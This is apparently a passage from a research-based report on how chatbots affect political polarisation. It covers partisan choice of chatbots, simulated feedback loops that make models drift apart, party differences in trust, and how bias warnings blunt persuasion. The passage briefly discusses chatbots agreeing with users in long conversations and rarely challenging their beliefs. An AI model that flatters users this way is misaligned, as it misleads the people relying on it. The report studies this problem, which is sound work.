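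A shared left lean complicates this, because the chatbot may challenge one party more than the other. In Timoneda's test on abortion, GPT-5.5 offered strong conservatives a compromise but told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. If those answers persuaded users, the parties would move closer together, but only because conservatives had moderated.

Months of real use might also have effects that a single chat does not. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that political content was more common in longer conversations across three collections of real chats. Longer conversations also give users more chances to reveal their views and chatbots more chances to agree. In a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, cited in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, people were nearly three times as likely to say that social media had made them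 doubt their beliefs as to say that AI had. That suggests chatbots rarely challenge their regular users, though doubting a belief is not the same as moderating it. As *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, records of real conversations are more realistic than experiments but can't by themselves show what caused a change.

### Is convergence on expert opinion a good thing?

Supporters of the Financial Times argument see agreement with experts as a large part of the benefit. The essayist Dan Williams, whom From Arse to Elbow quotes, argues that people often reject expert advice because experts can be partisan and condescending, and that a chatbot can pass on the same knowledge without making anyone feel looked down on. This helps when the question has a well-established answer. For example, a parent who stops believing that vaccines cause autism is better informed, and her children are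 safer.

The blogger replies that chatbots express conventional wisdom, so they will be wrong wherever experts are wrong. The blogger's main example is the 2008 financial crisis, which the post argues the political centre never satisfactorily explained. The risk grows if everyone relies on the same source. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a model by Peterson in which AI systematically leaves out information far from the average, and human knowledge shrinks to a narrow part of the truth. An economist with an unpopular but correct theory would then find it harder to get people to consider it, even if no chatbot had said anything false.

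Experts can do even less to settle disagreements about values. Learning from them that tariffs raise prices does no harm to a voter who still supports tariffs in order to preserve steel towns. If the chatbot also persuades her that her support is unreasonable, it has gone beyond what experts know.

The middle is also not always the best place to end up. In 1850, many Americans considered the demand for immediate abolition of slavery extreme, and moving someone who held that view towards the centre would have reduced polarisation. Hruschka and Appel note that polarisation can increase when marginalised groups demand equal power, and that reducing it is not a reasonable goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise undemocratic. They chose issues on which they thought compromise was legitimate.

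Burn-Murdoch's analysis combined questions about policy preferences with questions about beliefs, so the chatbots' pull towards the centre could come from correcting people's mistakes or from weakening their legitimate demands. The chatbots' refusal to endorse conspiracy theories is better evidence of a public benefit.

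## Will people with different politics end up using different chatbots?

A shared chatbot can bring partisans closer together only if both sides keep using it. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT slants its answers can quickly switch to a rival, and a company losing such users has a reason to offer them something they like better. Users could then be divided among chatbots with different outlooks instead of sharing one. In experiments, people's politics affect which chatbot they choose, which is called partisan sorting. In the United States, however, ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot in both parties in 2026, and the clearest signs of sorting involve much smaller products.

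### Why a shared lean might not last

Users will switch chatbots over politics only if they notice a political lean, care about it more than price, quality and habit, and find a good enough alternative. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that, among participants who had been told nothing about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

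There is less evidence that people care enough to switch chatbots. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, Republicans became modestly more interested in using them, according to an early abstract of the study in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). People who say they might use one chatbot more also won't necessarily stop using another.

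Grok is the best known of the rival chatbots. Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search openly try to attract conservatives, although Brookings found their performance uneven.

Researchers disagree about whether such a split would be bad. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that chatbots with different politics could worsen polarisation, because users might seek out the ones that reinforce their beliefs. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that variety would lower the stakes, since no single company would dictate values to everyone. But he also asked whether an AI that "only tells you things you already believe" is good for the people who choose it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he says the result could be either healthy competition between informed views or a media system that billionaires control.

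Both of Hall's points can be true at once, as they are for partisan newspapers. Together, the papers publish arguments from every side, but individual readers may see only one side.

### What people chose in an experiment

Michael Heseltine and colleagues tested whether politics affects which chatbot people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and builds on it. The 1,884 American participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. They saw either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and judged either political or general-knowledge answers first.

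Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, where participants earned money for accuracy. In a market with only two chatbots, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party's supporters chose the chatbot closer to their own politics.

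Payment evidently did not remove the gap, though it could have led people to ignore politics and look for the most accurate system. They may have sincerely believed that the system closer to their own views was more accurate. But the experiment doesn't show that payment widened the gap, and the paid task came after participants had compared the systems' answers.

People also tended to stick with their earlier choices. In the later task, 71% returned to a system they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four. The settings that Törnberg and colleagues derived from each version of the experiment imply a rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand names therefore seem to increase loyalty, but most of it appears without them. Some participants may have returned to a system because it gave the best answers.

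### How an audience could change a model

If Republicans and Democrats chose different chatbots, the chatbots might start to change. Companies train their models on people's feedback, so a chatbot with mostly Republican users could learn from mostly Republican feedback. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training pairs of identical models on feedback from different simulated audiences.

The experiment used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each question, a model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then picked the best and worst answers. For one copy of the model, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other copy the shares were reversed. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer whose option was most popular among real Democrats in the survey and rejected the one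 whose option was least popular. Training then made each copy more likely to give the kind of answer its users had preferred.

The researchers tested the two copies on 160 other questions that also divided the parties. The copies chose different answers on an average of 12.1% of these questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three. In all five training runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

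The changes could also spread to new subjects. When the researchers removed a whole area of politics from the training, such as economic policy, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed on 39.8% of questions about it. The political direction of the changes was less consistent in the other two models, and in Mistral the changes spread mainly to economic and welfare questions. So a company that trained a chatbot on its users' opinions about immigration might also change the chatbot's answers about taxes, but the results vary too much to predict the size of the change.

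These figures are not estimates of what is happening to commercial chatbots. The 90% audiences are far more one-sided than the choices in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, which were closer to 60%. The simulation also exaggerates party differences, because if 55% of Democrats favoured one of two options, every simulated Democrat would prefer it. Gentler training reduced the disagreement to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

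In a smaller test, Törnberg and colleagues showed how a company could prevent the split. They used a tiny version of Qwen and gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Under full pooling (the last row), both copies learned from the same kind of audience, so their remaining disagreement was probably due to chance in the training. Chance therefore explains only a little of the 31.9% disagreement in the small test. The researchers ran each setting just once, so the exact numbers might change if the test were repeated. The main experiment had no such comparison, but some of its 12% to 41% disagreement must also be due to chance.

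Pooling feedback is easier within one company than across the industry. OpenAI could balance feedback from its own Democratic and Republican users, but it can't include people who only use Grok. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that companies could share reference data or common tests without exchanging users' raw data. Someone would still have to decide whose preferences count in the shared set, and how far to protect minorities from the majority's.

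### When choice and feedback reinforce each other

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated what happens when users keep choosing chatbots and chatbots keep learning from their users. They placed 5,000 users and four chatbots on a political scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users formed two equal groups, centred on −0.4 and +0.4. The chatbots started close to zero, with small random differences.

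In each round, every user gives each chatbot a score that falls with political distance:

score = −*k* × |*x* − *m*|

Here *x* is the user's position, *m* is the chatbot's, and *k* is how much the user cares about politics. Users are more likely to choose a chatbot with a higher score, but they don't always do so. In some versions, the chatbot a user chose in the previous round gets a bonus, to represent habit. With *k* = 4 and only two chatbots, at −0.1 and +0.1, a user at +0.4 would pick the right-leaning one about 69% of the time.

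Each chatbot then moves towards its audience:

new *m* = *m* + *r*(*f* − *m*) − *p* × *m*

The average position in the feedback from the chatbot's users is *f*, and the chatbot's responsiveness to them is *r*. The last term, regularisation, pulls the chatbot back towards neutral with strength *p*. A company might do this by limiting how far each round of training can change the chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot's audience never changes, with 90% of its users at +0.4 and 10% at −0.4. Their average is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. With a responsiveness of 0.05 and regularisation of 0.01, a chatbot that starts at zero moves to 0.016 in the first round. It keeps moving right until the two pulls are equal:

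0.05 × (0.32 − *m*) = 0.01 × *m*

This gives *m* = 0.016 / 0.06, or about 0.27. The chatbot ends up near its audience but not quite as far right. Raising regularisation to 0.05 would stop it at 0.16. With a 60% audience, the average would be 0.08, and the chatbot would settle at about 0.07.

In the full simulation the audience does change, because a chatbot that has moved right attracts more right-wing users, who pull it further right. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". Whether a chatbot moves left or right depends almost entirely on the small random difference it starts with, so models could acquire opposing politics without any company intending it. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between chatbots, so that none learned from its own users, the spiral largely disappeared.

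The spiral starts only if users care enough about politics. In a simple case, two chatbots sit equally far to the left and right of zero, and every user is at exactly −0.4 or +0.4. A small difference between the chatbots then grows if *k* is above 3 and shrinks if it is below 3. With *k* = 4, as in the main simulation, the difference grows by about 2% a round, and the chatbots eventually settle about 0.26 either side of zero. With *k* = 2, it shrinks by about 2% a round and disappears.

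Heseltine and colleagues' results are compatible with values from about 1 to 4, because the same gap in choices could come from users who care a lot about a tiny political difference or care less about a larger one. The main simulation assumes something close to the strongest reading of the experiment. Under weaker readings, the chatbots may stay politically similar, though habit makes a split more likely. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits scenarios on both sides of the tipping point.

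The users in this simulation never change their opinions, so it shows models moving apart but is not direct evidence of whether people do. A chatbot at 0.27 is milder than its typical user at 0.4. Under the simple averaging rule, sorting users between such rival chatbots would therefore not increase extremism. It would still bring the parties slightly closer together, though by less than one shared chatbot would.

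The simulation also leaves out the people who run AI companies. Musk changed Grok's answers because he disliked them, without waiting for feedback from Republican users. Companies can also keep a model politically centrist while its audience shifts, or let it adapt to each user so that nobody has to switch chatbots to get answers they like. Because companies disclose little about how they use feedback, outsiders can't yet tell whether any commercial chatbot has drifted towards its audience's politics.

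### Choosing a fact-checker

People are much more likely to choose a chatbot that shares their politics when its politics are obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used two fact-checking chatbots built from the same model, GPT 5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other did the same for the right. Participants were not told the chatbots' politics, but they saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the first and Fox News and Breitbart for the second.

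In the second of two experiments, participants chose which chatbot would check political headlines for them. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The gap between liberals and conservatives in choosing the left-leaning chatbot was therefore about 53 points, far larger than the 19.9-point gap in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment. This is unsurprising because participants had only two options and the lists of outlets made the difference plain, whereas few people see such lists when choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini.

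If there were equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and moderates were left out, these choices would give the left-leaning chatbot an audience that was 71% liberal and the right-leaning one an audience that was 85% conservative. A conservative chatbot could end up with a smaller and more uniform audience, which would also make the feedback it gets from users more one-sided.

In two experiments with 705 participants in total, a chatbot's perceived politics made little difference to what people believed. Its fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones even when participants had opposing politics. Its perceived politics mattered only for true headlines distant from the participant's own politics, which gained less trust when an opposing chatbot confirmed them. People also followed chatbots that were wrong, so sorting people into different chatbots by politics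 would do more harm if one side's favourite were less accurate.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

The best evidence of political sorting outside the laboratory comes from X, Musk's social network, where users can publicly ask a chatbot whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 such requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. The overall political leaning of X's users can't explain this difference, because both chatbots were available there.

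Republicans on X were probably choosing Grok for its name, owner or reputation. Its measured lean can't explain their choice by itself, because in blind ratings late that summer, the public judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. A chatbot's perceived lean can therefore attract an audience that its actual answers would not.

Grok and Perplexity also often gave different verdicts. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. Neither was clearly the better source. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

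In a related survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity changed people's beliefs. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

X is an unusual setting, though. Someone who tags Grok under a politician's post may want to win a public argument, and so would pick the chatbot most likely to agree with them. Someone who asks ChatGPT about tariffs in private doesn't have that motive.

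### An alternative to partisan sources

Chatbots could also reduce political sorting if people who avoid sources from the other side are willing to consult a machine. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* describes three experiments. In the first, 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people earned money for checking political facts correctly. They preferred AI to a supporter of the other party by 0.47 standard deviations, and even to a supporter of their own party by 0.23, although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent.

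A third experiment, with 277 people, used a nonpolitical task, sorting shapes into categories. Participants still preferred AI to someone from the other party, by 0.19 standard deviations, but no longer preferred it to someone from their own. This suggests that people are drawn to AI partly because they want to avoid partisans, especially when the subject is political.

These results are compatible with the partisan gap that Heseltine and colleagues found, because the participants faced a different choice. A Republican may trust any chatbot more than a Democratic activist and still prefer Grok to Claude. The researchers attribute AI's appeal to its apparent neutrality, so a chatbot with a partisan reputation would lose some of that appeal. The reactions to Grok's name on X suggest that this can happen quickly.

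### Do Democrats use AI more?

Democrats and Republicans may use AI at different rates for reasons unrelated to politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup's surveys of American workers to compare how often members of each party use AI at work. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used it at least a few times a week.

Most of that gap comes from education and jobs. Among the 17,369 workers in the 2024 and 2025 data, 57% of Democrats had at least a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. The raw gap in frequent use was 4.8 percentage points. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education and backgrounds, it fell to 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI often.

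The study doesn't distinguish between AI products, but it suggests that raw usage figures can be misleading evidence of political sorting. If Claude had more Democratic users than ChatGPT, the reason could be that programmers and academics like Claude. Similarly, City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports a British poll in which Labour supporters were the heaviest users of AI assistants. Use was also much higher among people under 35, so age might explain some of Labour's lead.

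Work limits sorting in another way. Many people use whichever assistant their employer has bought, whatever they think of its politics.

Outside work, Democrats and Republicans differ little in their use of chatbots. The Pew Research Center found that equal shares of the two parties' supporters use them. In the May poll that caucusai reported, 15% of those voting for Democrats in the midterms and 17% of those voting for Republicans said they were likely to use a chatbot for political information.

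### Which chatbots do the two parties use?

Few surveys break down the use of each chatbot by party. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, by the market research company EMI Research Solutions, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the most popular products ranked in the same order in both parties. If Republicans were abandoning ChatGPT over its political lean, they should be using it less than Democrats, but they were using it slightly more.

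The survey's respondents probably use AI more than the average American. 51% had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, while Pew found that 44% of adults use it at all. This heavier use makes the survey's percentages too high for the whole country, but is less likely to have hidden a large difference between the parties.

The chatbots that divided the parties in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment also have few users. In a March survey of 2,021 adults for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 5% for Grok and 3% for Claude. Pew found that 8% of people ever use Grok. Republicans and people who lean Republican are roughly half of American adults, so even if every Grok user were one of them, only about one in six of them would use it.

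Many of those people must use other chatbots as well. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 49% of adults use any chatbot, but the shares using each of seven products add up to 116%, so the average user has more than two. A Republican who asks Grok about immigration may ask ChatGPT about his mortgage, so a partisan gap in who uses Grok would not mean that he has stopped using the chatbots that Democrats use.

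He might still keep his political questions for Grok, but data from real conversations suggest that few people do. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that in August, between 70% and 85% of the people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, with Gemini second. These figures come from the company's own panel and don't show the users' politics. If half of these people supported each party, a share above 75% would mean that most of them in each party used ChatGPT. At 70%, most of one party's supporters could still have used other chatbots, but only if more than 90% of the other party's supporters used ChatGPT.

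Attitudes to AI companies have become more partisan, but they don't match the political lean measured in the companies' chatbots. In a May poll that Axios (2026) published with Harris, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024, although its models lean left more consistently than any others in American tests. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties, even though the company had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration. Opinions of AI companies seem to depend more on the companies' relations with the government, and on fears about jobs, than on how their chatbots answer political questions. If more users do start choosing chatbots along party lines, the first to leave ChatGPT could as easily be Democrats who dislike OpenAI's politics as Republicans who dislike the chatbot's political lean.

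Awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 points, to about 38%, but active use rose by only 1.5 points, according to Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel*. Preferences have also shifted from ChatGPT to products with no partisan reputation. Between February and July 2026, the share of American AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points, according to YouGov data in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* (2026). Gemini, the major chatbot that came closest to neutral in American tests, gained the most, at 6.8 points, and Microsoft's Copilot gained 3. So the market is becoming less concentrated, but it is not yet dividing by party.

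## Does a perceived lean reduce trust in AI?

A chatbot's popularity is a poor guide to how much people trust it, because they can lose trust in it and keep using it. *AI Trust Report 2026*, published by the polling company Morning Consult, reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, while the share of people who said they used AI kept rising (Laughlin, 2026).

Direct evidence on trust is mixed. In an experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made them harder to persuade. But in national surveys, Republicans trust AI more than Democrats do, even though Republicans are more likely to think ChatGPT leans against them.

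### When distrust is justified

Trust is a person's attitude to a source, whereas a source is trustworthy if it is reliable enough on a given question to deserve that trust. A conservative who discounts ChatGPT's view of gun control because OpenAI's models lean left in tests is adjusting his trust to the evidence. But that lean is a bad reason to ignore ChatGPT when it gives him the correct deadline for his tax return.

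People can also trust a chatbot too much. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, says chatbot users do. It cites interviews from October 2025 in which users said they generally trusted chatbots and distrusted news media, although the group says chatbots rely mostly on the same media. The complaint has some merit, since a summary of slanted articles will usually repeat some of the slant. However, a summary that draws on many outlets can also be more reliable than any one of them.

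Surveys measure how much people trust chatbots, but not how much trust chatbots deserve, so a fall in trust is not in itself evidence of harm. People may have trusted chatbots too much before.

### Trust in an answer, a product and AI in general

Poll results vary greatly with what pollsters ask people to trust. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. In a February poll with the Economist, YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general and found that 58% trusted it little or not at all.

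Yet people who use AI think fairly well of the main products. In a separate ranking, YouGov (2026) scored each AI brand by the share of AI users who said its information was accurate minus the share who said it was inaccurate. ChatGPT scored 30.3, Gemini 25.3 and Claude 14.4. The ranking left out people who avoid AI, who are probably the most distrustful. Little-known products also tend to score closer to zero, because people with no opinion count towards neither share. Claude's lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its users doubt it.

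Trust in AI also differs from trust in the businesses that use it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults. But in YouGov's February poll, younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI.

A political lean should matter most for trust in individual answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model it tested except Grok. A conservative may dislike ChatGPT's answer about immigration but still rely on ChatGPT for tasks with no obvious politics, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

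### Which party trusts AI more?

Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats did in YouGov's February poll, which suggests that a perceived left-wing lean is not the main influence on trust. Gallup also found that Republicans had the most trust of any political group in businesses' use of AI, at 35%, down from 41% a year earlier. Labow reports that Republicans were also less likely to think AI was developing too quickly, at 54% compared with 76% of Democrats in AP-NORC's September poll.

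The Pew Research Center asked about confidence in both 2024 and 2026, which makes it possible to see when the parties diverged.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

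In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but in 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. A CBS News poll found a similar pattern, with most Democrats and independents doubting that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and Republicans divided. These questions were about the government, so a chatbot's political lean can hardly explain the answers.

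Confidence in AI companies moved in the same directions, but by less. Changes in the chatbots' politics could not explain this either. Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. Democrats lost confidence in AI companies even though the companies' chatbots still mostly leaned left.

Republican trust fell from 2025 to 2026 in Gallup's figures but rose from 2024 to 2026 in Pew's. It may have risen after the election and then partly slipped back, which would explain both results.

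These comparisons don't rule out a smaller effect of perceived lean. Republicans might trust AI even more if they thought it was neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing models to be neutral modestly raised Republicans' interest in using them.

### What the party gap follows instead

The Harris Poll (2026), which ranks company reputations annually with Axios, attributes much of Democrats' growing scepticism to fears about jobs, economic disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies. It attributes Republicans' greater trust partly to the administration's enthusiasm for AI. The change in Pew's figures fits this second explanation well.

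Fear of job losses better explains why trust in AI is low overall than why the parties differ. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In an Anthropic survey, job loss was the top fear in both parties, worrying 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Axios reports a slightly larger gap over people's own prospects, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their careers and wages. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The parties differed more over limiting environmental damage and competing with other countries.

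AI companies' own politics also affect what people think of them. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give the military broader access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth.

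*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that political donations by AI companies and their executives had already inspired QuitGPT, a boycott among left-wing organisers. The boycott gained momentum at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to work on the military's classified networks just after the government blacklisted Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) cites an estimate that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% on 28 February. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reported that Claude then rose above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. The boycotters objected to donations and a military contract, not to ChatGPT's answers. The boycott was also small relative to ChatGPT's audience. In the Ipsos survey that March, ten times as many Americans had used ChatGPT in the past week as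 had used Claude.

Despite the quarrel with Hegseth, Anthropic's overall reputation differed little between the parties in May. Voters who had to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth mostly followed their party, but people rating a company overall may also consider other things, including whether its products work.

Pew also asked people who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about data privacy and accuracy came next. Political bias was not among the five reasons Pew offered, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots because of it.

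### What an accusation of bias does

Surveys can't separate the effect of a perceived lean from the effects of people's other opinions about AI. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, isolated it with an experiment in their paper *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of their beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to persuade people of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

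Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **No information:** a blank waiting screen.
- **General notice:** a reminder that no AI system is perfectly neutral, despite companies' efforts to reduce bias.
- **Light warning:** a message that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's outlook.
- **Strong warning:** a similar message, along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

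The strong warning used true information about Altman, chosen according to the reader's party. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party.

When people received no information, their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning cut persuasion by 28% (uncertainty range 16% to 40%). The light warning cut it by 23%, which suggests that the material about Altman added little. The general notice had no detectable effect.

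The strong warning also made people less likely to drop the belief entirely or switch to the economists' side (22.1% did, compared with 34.4% without the warning).

The warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans. The strong warning had a slightly larger effect on Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Republicans were already more suspicious of ChatGPT, so some may have been discounting its arguments before they saw any warning.

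People responded to the strong warning by writing and arguing more rather than disengaging. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisans defending themselves against an opponent, although they used another language model to judge how argumentative each person was.

The warning did less damage to trust in chatbots generally than to the conversation itself.

| What people judged after the conversation | Effect of the strong warning, in standard deviations |
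|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot's arguments were | −0.31 |
| Whether politicians should use AI to learn about policy | −0.24 |
| How likely they were to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions in future | −0.20 |
| How far they trusted AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the standard deviation of trust were one point on the five-point scale, the effect would equal one person in ten lowering their trust by one point. Most participants had presumably used or heard about chatbots for years, and one message about political bias would not completely change their opinion of chatbots.

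People were randomly assigned to the screens, so the accusation must have caused these differences. This shows that people respond to being told about a bias. But every group used the same model with the same instructions, so the experiment did not test how people react to a chatbot that really is more slanted, or whether they would notice a mild lean themselves and trust the chatbot less because of it.

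### Distrust blocks good arguments as well as bad ones

The same resistance could protect people from a slanted chatbot, but only partly, since 72% of the persuasive effect remained after the strong warning. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default summaries of history moved readers by 2.5% of the scale's width compared with Wikipedia. If a warning reduced that effect by the same proportion, it would fall to 1.8%. A warning therefore prevents much more persuasion by a campaign's persuasive chatbot than by an ordinary one, which has little influence to begin with.

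The drawback is that people also resist accurate corrections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strong warning kept about 12 in every 100 people from completely abandoning a mistaken belief. One of the six beliefs, that the government *should* balance its budget as a household does, is not purely factual. But whether tax cuts pay for themselves is an empirical question, and a voter who gets it wrong may misjudge a candidate's whole economic plan.

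DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion even when the chatbot argued for a view associated with the participant's own party. People apparently distrusted the chatbot without considering which way the alleged bias would push. Ideally, they would use a warning to decide which arguments to doubt. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues *against* rent control. The argument goes against the alleged bias, so she has more reason to believe it than if ChatGPT had supported the left's usual position.

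Noticing a bias unaided may have less effect than hearing an accusation. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed that a model was biased shifted their budgets about as much as people who didn't. That comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have differed in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also told people not only that there was a bias, but that it was against their own side.

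### Can political attacks lower trust whatever the models say?

An attack on an AI company's politics may have little to do with its chatbot. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". According to 404 Media, he was referring to the company's support for a Californian safety law and its opposition to a ban on state regulation. Someone who saw only the word "woke" could easily have taken it to describe Claude's answers. Yet Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the models closest to neutral in tests with political quizzes.

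DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that such attacks can work regardless of what a chatbot says. The researchers portrayed the same product as left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats, and both groups became harder to persuade. OpenAI's models lean left in American tests, so the warning shown to Democrats was wrong about the direction of the slant, but it worked at least as well as the one shown to Republicans. Altman's donations and statements gave each party something to object to.

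A real campaign might have a weaker or a stronger effect. It could be weaker because people may hear an accusation weeks before they next use a chatbot, and the company can respond. In the experiment, participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and nobody offered a rebuttal. A real campaign's effect could be stronger because politicians repeat their accusations for months, and voters may find a leader of their own party more convincing than an anonymous message in a survey. The experiment measured trust only once after the warning, within minutes, so it can't show whether the effect fades or builds up.

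So far, the campaign against "woke AI" has not made Republicans trust AI less than Democrats do. Trump and his allies have attacked the politics of some chatbots while promoting the industry as a whole, and their supporters seem to have noticed the promotion more. A Democratic campaign against companies close to Trump would not be weakened by the same mixed message, because many Democrats already distrust those companies. It could lead Democrats to reject accurate answers from chatbots that mostly lean toward their own views.

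Companies can try to protect themselves by making their chatbots' answers more balanced and publicising the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic did this in November 2025, as the administration stepped up its attacks, and described how it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth. This may reassure people who dislike a chatbot's answers, but it offers much less to those who object to a company's military contract or its chief executive's donations.

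## Can balanced answers reduce these risks, and what do they cost?

A balanced answer states the main opposing positions on a contested question and endorses none of them. In a large American experiment, people on both sides of 20 political issues approved of such answers almost equally, and only slightly less than they approved of answers that took their own side. Balance could help a chatbot used by both sides keep their trust. It does less for viewpoint diversity, because everyone may read the same two arguments. It can also mislead people when the evidence clearly favours one side.

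### Neutrality as equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Jonathan Stray, David Yang and colleagues define a neutral answer by how much people on each side of an issue approve of it. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Of the answers that remain, which economists call the Pareto frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

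Suppose a chatbot could answer a question about gun control in five ways, and each side rates each answer from 0 to 1. The scores are invented.

| Possible answer | Approval from supporters of stricter laws | Approval from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter laws | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Argues against them | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Leans towards stricter laws | 0.72 | 0.60 |
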